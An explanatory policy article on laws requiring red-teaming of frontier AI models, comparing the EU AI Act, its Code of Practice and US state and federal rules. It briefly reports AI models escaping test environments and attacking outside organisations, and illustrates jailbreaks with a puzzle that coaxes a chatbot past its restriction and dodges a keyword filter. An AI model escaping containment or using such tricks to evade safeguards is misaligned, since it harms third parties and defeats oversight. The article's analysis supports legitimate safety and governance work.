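# Legal requirements for adversarial testing of frontier AI models, and whether they can keep pace with new attacks

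## What red-teaming is and what a rule about it can fix

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary would. The method comes from computer security, and developers, government institutes and outside specialists now apply it to AI. Some laws require it of companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), and legislators have proposed more. Statutes usually identify a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue.

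A legal duty to test models is hard to keep current because people find new ways to attack a model within days or weeks, while laws and technical standards take years to write and revise. Whether such a duty can stay useful depends on the kind of test required and on what counts as keeping up with new attacks.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers use several at once, so that an attacker who gets past one still meets another. For example, the AI company Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to decline dangerous requests. It also added safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they judge dangerous. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a less capable model answers blocked queries instead. Anthropic also lists access controls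 and offline monitoring, which searches past use for signs of misuse. A developer that finds such signs can ban the account.

Much of the protection comes from the classifiers. When Anthropic tested its first generation of them, the success rate of attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. But classifiers miss some attacks and block some innocent requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

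*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, divides safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards act on a person who already has access to the model, and access safeguards keep dangerous people out. Maintenance safeguards, which are the ones new attacks strain, keep the other two effective over time.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a bookshop instructs its website's chatbot never to give away the ending of a novel. A tester asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines. The tester then asks for a crossword whose answers are the names of all the innocent characters, and works out the murderer from the missing name. If the trick works for only one novel, it is a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks one specific behaviour. If the same wording works for every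 novel in the shop, it is a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

A quiz or a game of charades would disguise the question in much the same way as the crossword, and a test standard might treat all such games as a single attack family, a group of attacks that share a mechanism. A tester might also notice that the chatbot's filter reacts to the word "murderer" and write a puzzle that avoids it. That would be an adaptive attack, one that someone designs or adjusts after studying the particular defence.

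The bookshop's problem also applies to real models, where the stakes are higher. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and expects people to find many minor ones and some narrow harmful ones. On that view, developers probably could not comply with a law requiring a model that nobody can jailbreak.

### How red-teaming differs from other tests

Several other tests are related to red-teaming. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In the bookshop example, it would test whether the model knows the endings at all. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described two forms. One compares how far bad actors could get on a harmful task using AI with how far they could get using existing tools such as internet search. The other measures how well a model carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser.

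A static benchmark tests every model with the same fixed set of prompts or attacks, so its scores are easy to reproduce and compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that red-teamers can adapt their inputs to the system they are testing. This flexibility makes their results somewhat harder to compare. An audit checks a company's conduct against a stated requirement, such as whether the bookshop ran the tests it promised and kept the results, and can be done without using the chatbot.

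Penetration testing looks for ways into ordinary software, such as a route into the bookshop's server that would let an intruder rewrite the chatbot's instructions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how this differs from red-teaming an AI model. A common software flaw comes from an isolated mistake, which a programmer can often fix with a small change to the code. AI models fail for reasons that even their makers often cannot trace, and many of their best-known weaknesses have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool image classifiers, with little progress in making the classifiers more robust. The paper nonetheless recommends merging the two kinds of team, because real attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. That is a good reason for rules to cover the surrounding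 software as well as the model.

One model can do badly on one of these tests and well on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of a single model. Fable is for general use and has strict safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted customers and has looser ones. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it recorded the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. But it found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1. A rule that barred dangerous capabilities would therefore stop this model, while a rule that barred critical jailbreaks would let Fable 5.1 through. The jailbreak finding cannot be carried over to Mythos, because it depends on the safeguards as well as the model.

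People do not always keep to these distinctions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "red teaming" as a generic name for adversarial testing, jailbreaking and related approaches, including automated runs of ready-made attacks. A statute that requires "adversarial testing" without defining it could therefore cover anything from an afternoon of scripted attacks to months of expert work.

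### Attack success rates

Testers often report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that get the harmful result. Suppose the bookshop's testers choose 50 novels and make ten attempts on each, 500 in all. If 20 attempts extract an ending, the rate is 4%. But if those 20 successes fall on just eight of the novels, the rate counted by novel is eight out of 50, or 16%. Researchers call both figures the attack success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the count by request (here, by novel), in which one success in any number of attempts marks the whole request as broken.

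The chance of at least one successful attack rises with the number of attempts, even if the model is equally resistant to each one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for 100.

Real attempts are not independent. The best published figures concern prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for two models from mid-2026, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older one. The last column below applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

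| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula overshoots every time, probably because some requests are much easier to break than others. If half of all requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts break only 43% of the requests. The model in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution. The share of requests still unbroken then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, far more slowly than the exponential fall in the simple formula. Under either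 model, the success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to how many requests an attacker can break with many attempts.

The person or program that judges whether an answer was harmful matters as much as the count. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models and scored the answers in several ways. Attacks that translated the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program checked the answers for phrases of refusal, but only 2.7% of the time when another AI model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes were useless. For one of the models, 31 of 50 final answers merely translated the request back into English.

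The same experiments show that trying a request only once can miss harmful answers. Llama 2, one of the three models, gave no harmful answers when the testers made each of 50 harmful requests once, in plain words. When they made each request 100 times, still in plain words, the AI judge found at least one harmful answer to half of them. Llama 2 is an old and weak model, and some of its answers were incoherent, so the figures do not apply to frontier systems.

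The test setting can also change the result. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

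Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. They liken a careless comparison to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Developers do not yet report their results in the same way. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, OpenAI gave a single score and Google published no such test. A law that capped the attack success rate at, say, 1% but let the developer choose the judge, the number of attempts and the setting would constrain developers very little.

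### The four things a rule can fix

A testing rule can specify who tests, when they test, which attacks they use and what result the law requires. If lawmakers leave any of these open, the developer usually decides.

The tester may be the developer's own staff, a hired firm or a government institute. Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 internally before launch, and Quartz (2026) reported that the US government, the UK institute and outside organisations also spent thousands of hours red-teaming them. The choice of tester affects the findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly.

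A rule can require testing before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. It can also require tests at intervals or after certain events. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment because safeguards that were strong enough at launch may weaken as new jailbreaks develop.

The choice of attacks is the part of a testing rule that goes out of date fastest. A legislature can specify a static test or a list of attack families, or it can write a state-of-the-art clause, which requires testing by the best current methods without naming them. Threat-led testing, already familiar to banks, bases each exercise on current intelligence about real attackers. In Europe, the detail may be set out in a harmonised standard, a technical document that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the law. Any text that names particular attacks has an update lag, the time between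 a new attack's appearance and its inclusion in the required tests.

A rule could cap the attack success rate, or require that testers find no universal jailbreak after a set amount of effort. It could also set a minimum for the money or expert time needed to find a jailbreak that works reliably. Or it could require only testing and reporting, without any particular result.

Red-teaming that finds no successful attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it appears when the danger is rare. If an attack works once in 100 attempts, 300 independent attempts will all fail only about 5% of the time, so 300 failures are decent evidence that the true success rate is lower. If it works once in 10,000 attempts, all 300 will fail 97% of the time, so the same result is almost useless for ruling out an attack that rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the boundary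 between these cases and checks eight sets of tests against it. The tests were adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### What "keeping up" can mean

Critics and defenders of mandatory red-teaming often disagree about whether law can "keep up" with attackers, which can mean at least three things. One is that the required tests include the attacks people are using now. The update lag measures success in that sense, and a regulator who revised a list of attacks every month would do well on that measure.

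It can also mean that passing a test predicts resistance to attacks nobody has yet devised, which is much harder to achieve. Passing a test based on the same monthly list might predict nothing of the kind, because a developer can train a model to withstand only the listed attacks and leave it open to the next one.

Keeping pace can also mean that the rule leads developers to learn of a weakness and fix it before someone uses it to do serious harm. In this sense, a test that missed the weakness would not count as a failure if another part of the rule, such as a duty to receive reports and act on them, led developers to fix it in time.

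Fable 5's first weeks show how these meanings differ. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, after the red-teaming that Quartz described. By June 12 the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. According to Anthropic, the bypass was minor and exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding, and access returned on July 1. The tests before release had not led to safeguards that stopped this technique, but the repair took under three weeks. Another company's report and a government order prompted the repair, rather than a scheduled test.

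## Testing duties now in force

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce that duty since August 2, 2026. California's law, in force since January 2026, instead requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. New York and Illinois have enacted laws much like California's, but neither takes effect until January 2027. None of these laws specifies an attack that testers must try or a score that a model must reach.

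### The wording of Article 55

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that put a model on the EU market, to evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". A protocol is a set procedure that two laboratories could follow to run much the same test. The Act does not name one. It leaves the detail to a future harmonised standard and lets providers rely on a code of practice until then.

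The protocols and tools must also reflect "the state of the art". This is in tension with "standardised", because a standardised test stays fixed once people agree on it, while the best ways of attacking a model change within weeks. For example, a developer might run a set of jailbreak prompts that the whole industry used two years ago. The procedure is standard, but a competent attacker today would use something better. On the most natural reading, this developer has not met the duty, because the protocol must be current as well as shared. No enforcement decision has yet confirmed that reading.

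The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The Act does not define adversarial testing, so this wording alone sets no minimum level of effort. The developer must keep a record but need not publish it, and the authorities must keep whatever they obtain confidential. The wording refers to the model and not to the product built around it, so a developer could comply and still miss attacks through the surrounding software.

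The developer must test "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". A systemic risk, roughly, is one that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could do serious damage across the EU, for instance to public health or security. Testing whether users can make a chatbot swear would not meet this requirement. The Commission could also argue that a developer that chose attacks it expected to fail was not trying to identify risks. Because the purpose includes mitigation, a developer that finds a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons cannot just file the result and release the model unchanged. The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

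Recital 114 in the Act's preamble, reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, calls for evaluation of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and allows either internal or independent external testing. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties, so a developer could probably satisfy Article 55 using only its own staff.

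### Which models the Act covers

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice assumed that the duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that accompanies the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

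### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 to show developers how to meet the Act's obligations. The Safety and Security chapter is voluntary and far more specific than Article 55. Companies that sign it promise "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and its glossary describes the state of the art as going "beyond best practice". A signatory that does only what its competitors do could therefore fall short of that commitment.

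Under the chapter, testers must draw out a model's full abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. This work is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a dangerous model look harmless. If the scenario involves a well-funded criminal group that writes its own software and retrains the model on chosen examples, typing questions into a chat window is not enough. Testers must also reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities during the test, and do some open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody listed in advance.

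Signatories must also test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", and the chapter gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks (further training that strips out refusals) as examples. The more the decision to release a model relies on its safeguards, the deeper the testing must be. Claude Fable 5.1 would therefore need deep testing, because Anthropic judged the underlying model able to help someone make a known weapon. Testers must consider whether anyone has already got past the safeguards and how likely it is that the safeguards' effectiveness "will change in the future". This in effect requires them to forecast attacks nobody has devised yet, and the chapter does not explain how.

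Signatories do the full assessment before they put a model on the market and repeat it after certain changes, with lighter, often automated, tests in between. They normally have to use independent evaluators as well as their own staff. A company that searches early and finds no qualified independent evaluators may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The chapter also sets something close to a pass mark. For each main risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers in advance and adds a safety margin, which must allow for people getting round the safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. Otherwise, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then reassess the risks.

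Each signatory writes its own criteria, though. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) sees some value in fixing them beforehand, because a company then cannot quietly raise its tolerance for risk just before a launch. But two developers with different limits could get identical test results and reach opposite decisions, and both would have followed the Code if each could justify its limits.

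### Signing the Code, and what the Commission can enforce

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. By then, CSET reported, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had voiced support, and all four later signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. This makes their case easier, but the Commission could still find against them. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the law, but Article 55 grants that presumption only to companies that follow a harmonised standard.

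For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. For adversarial testing, access to the model may be the most useful of these powers, because the Commission's experts could try their own attacks and compare the results with what the developer reported.

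### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on September 29, 2025. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53's approach "very light-touch". The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

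California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies and its use of third parties to assess both. Red-teaming, jailbreaks and adversarial testing are not on the list, so a developer could write a valid framework that mentioned none of them.

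California's law gets most of its force from requiring developers to comply with the standards they set in their own frameworks. If a framework promises 1,000 hours of expert red-teaming before each release, that promise becomes a legal duty. The developer can later cut the figure to 100 hours, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A large developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish only basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses, and does not have to publish any test results.

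Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model or loss of control over it, but only if someone is hurt or killed, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A newly found jailbreak does not qualify by itself, so California law would not have required Anthropic to report the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 until it led to harm, even if it had been far more serious than it was.

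New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's wording but is stricter in places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and they have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

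Illinois went further in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's law as the first in the country to require a yearly independent audit. The framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must have access to people with technical expertise in model safety, and can read the unredacted documents. The auditor's task is "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran every attack it had promised to run, without trying any of those attacks or assessing their quality.

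The table sets these texts side by side. The row for the Code applies only to companies that signed it.

| Rule | Who tests | When | Which attacks | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer or outside testers | Chiefly before release | State-of-the-art methods, unnamed | None stated, but the developer must mitigate systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer and, normally, outside evaluators | Before release and after certain changes | Methods at least equal to those of the relevant attackers | Risk acceptable by the developer's own criteria |
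| California SB 53 | Developer decides | Developer decides, with a summary due by release | Developer decides | Compliance with its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois (framework from 2028) | As in California, with a yearly compliance audit | As in California | As in California | As in California |

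The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because the largest developers will operate in all three states. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of systems trained above a computing threshold, but does not prescribe adversarial tests. China is the main exception to these open-ended duties, because its rules for public chatbots rely on banks of test questions.

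### A developer that tests with weak attacks

Suppose a developer tests its model on 1,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet, all more than a year old. The model has already learned to refuse most of them. The developer tries each prompt once, finds that three work, and reports an attack success rate of 0.3%. That figure is accurate but almost useless for predicting what a determined attacker could do next week.

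This developer has probably broken EU law. It conducted and documented a test, but its methods did not reflect the state of the art. If it signed the Code, the breach is clearer, because its testers did not match the attackers they were supposed to imitate.

The harder problem is detecting weak testing. Before releasing a model, signatories send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office needs staff who know the current attacks well enough to recognise when a developer has tested with weak ones. In 2025 the Code's drafters praised the office's staff but said there were too few of them, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Outsiders are less able to help because, as CSET points out, signatories have to publish summaries of their reports only under limited conditions.

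The information developers choose to publish allows some comparison of their testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the reported testing of eight models, each from a different developer, with the Code's elicitation clause. It recorded, for example, whether testers gave a model more computing time or scored it on several attempts instead of one. This kind of comparison can identify weak tests that developers disclose, but it cannot distinguish a developer that tested badly from one that tested well and published little. CSET also cites a review from before the Code in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and even those tests appeared to lack validity. Those findings are from 2025, and practice at the leading companies has changed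 since.

The same developer has probably not broken California law. If its framework describes testing models against a published collection of jailbreak prompts, it has followed the framework, and its summary is true. The state could act if the developer claimed the test proved that its safeguards could withstand attacks by experts, because the law forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. But the developer would not be liable if the claim was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. An Illinois auditor would also find little to object to, except perhaps in the required assessment of the company's internal controls.

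### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose the developer trains a stronger model and gives it only to its own engineers, who use it for six months to write software and run experiments. Customers can't jailbreak it, but an employee could still misuse it, an outsider could manipulate it through prompt injection, and the model could cause damage on its own.

California's law covers this case fairly directly. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not it releases one. A large developer's framework must cover risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see these summaries, because they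 are exempt from California's public records law. The transparency report, which summarizes test results, is due only when the developer makes the model available to a third party.

The EU's position is less certain. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing a model on the market means first making it available there. A developer that never offers its model to anyone therefore has a good argument that Article 55 never applied to it. The Commission might answer that using a model for six months to write a company's everyday software is ordinary use, not research.

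Under the Code, signatories assess risks during development and after release, and decide whether to go ahead with the "use" of a model, which includes their own use. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, so it cannot cover models that the Act leaves out.

### The first enforcement cases and the research exemption

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this legal question a practical one. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

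OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

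Sources disagree on whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Lawyers told reporters that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources, however, said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

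The lawyers can point to the definition, which explicitly excludes pre-release research and development. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, release and use, and under the recital, they should evaluate the model before its first release. If everything before release were exempt, those passages would have very little to apply to.

One way to reconcile them is to read the duty as requiring a company, once it releases a model, to show that it tested the model properly beforehand, without regulating its conduct in the laboratory before release. This reading fits the text reasonably well. But red-teaming often involves giving a capable model few safeguards and asking it to attack something, so the Act would, oddly, require a hazardous activity without requiring that it be done safely. The Commission may have a stronger case if the models involved were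 versions of ones already on sale, because a provider's duties to assess and reduce risk continue after release.

A ruling in the Commission's favor would have limited implications for red-teaming, because the incidents raise the question of whether the companies contained their models. A company can contain a model perfectly while testing it only with outdated jailbreaks.

### The case for starting with disclosure

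Three American states chose to require disclosure, though Article 55 may require better tests than California does. Defenders of the states' approach argue that nobody yet knows enough to write the better rule. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A statute that listed the jailbreaks of 2025 would by now direct testers to the wrong attacks, a problem that a duty to publish the current framework and latest results avoids.

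The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad policy if they act too soon and leave people exposed if they wait. Disclosure offers them a way to act while still learning. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and later laws can draw on the findings. The report presents California's law as a first step and calls for the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

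Disclosure also gives companies' testing promises legal force. Before SB 53, a developer that dropped a voluntary promise to test its models risked bad press, but a large developer now breaks the law if it does so while its published framework still contains the promise.

Publishing a test does not improve it. The developer with its 1,000 old jailbreak prompts can meet every duty in California, and its summary may look better than that of a rival whose experts worked for months and found real weaknesses. A reader comparing the two attack success rates would prefer the wrong company. Publication helps only if it includes enough detail about the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge for an expert to spot the difference, but SB 53 requires only summaries. The legislature seems to have seen the problem, since its findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". However,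 the duties that follow let each developer report on assessments it designed itself and redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

Defenders of disclosure could accept all this and still prefer it for now, because regulators cannot demand good tests until they can recognise one, and a few years of published results might teach them how. That is plausible if the results are detailed enough to learn from and someone in government has the skill to interpret them. The largest developers must meet both California's rules and the EU's. If one of them describes a weak test on its website to satisfy California, the AI Office can use that description as evidence when it examines whether the company has complied with Article 55.

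## Voluntary government testing and the proposals to make it compulsory

No US federal law requires developers to red-team frontier models or to let anyone else do so. Government experts in the US and Britain test some models before release, but only when the companies agree. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make such tests compulsory, but none of their bills has become law.

### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

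In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their red-team tests with the federal government. It gave officials no power to block the release of a model if its results alarmed them. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Any president can revoke an executive order, which is one reason to put such a requirement in a statute.

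After that, federal testing depended on agreements between companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with CAISI's predecessor. In May 2026 the department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. No statute requires a company to sign such an agreement.

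The public has since learned less about the results. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI staff had begun answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The story, which PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026), uses the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI's new name.

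### Executive Order 14409

The new order grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. Trump called off the signing of an earlier version in May. He disliked parts of the text and said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The version he signed on June 2 cut the government's time to review a new model from 90 days to 30 and was otherwise almost the same, LaCasse reported in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*.

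Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the review and requires several agencies to build a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

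The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. This period comes before the model's release to other trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. A company could therefore hand over a model for two days, release it to its partners on the third and still be within the framework the order describes.

The order calls for a capability evaluation, not red-teaming of a model's safeguards, and section 3 mentions neither safeguards nor jailbreaks. The benchmark could show that a model is able to break into a hospital's network, but not whether a user could get the public version to do so with a jailbreak prompt. It also does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

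The order gives officials no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming on the last day of a review. Section 3 rules out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if officials kept asking for more time.

The NYU Stern Center argues that the same section could also help a compulsory regime, because it starts work on a government benchmark for identifying when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which such a regime would need. That is a fair point for hacking, but a future law that covered other dangers or tested safeguards would need tools that the order does not call for.

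### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On August 3 a White House official said they had finished on time, but the White House would not reveal the contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed this and reported a meeting with industry the next day. Only companies that take part will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order calls for a classified benchmark but does not specify whether the rest of the framework should be public.

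The White House had not published its framework for testing AI models by September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain has a direct interest in the last question because its testers depend on American companies for access.

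Secrecy may also favour the largest developers, because a small company cannot easily prepare for a review whose terms it has not read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

A secret test could in principle keep up with attackers better than a public one. The NSA could add a new hacking technique to its benchmark within days, without consulting anyone, and developers could not train their models to pass tests they had not seen. But outsiders cannot check how recently the benchmark was updated.

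### Pressure without a legal duty

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The government had never before applied such controls directly to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Officials could therefore restrict a release under export law, though not under the order.

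On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, another article by Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer and made the framework "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly argues that the order created a "de facto involuntary" approval regime.

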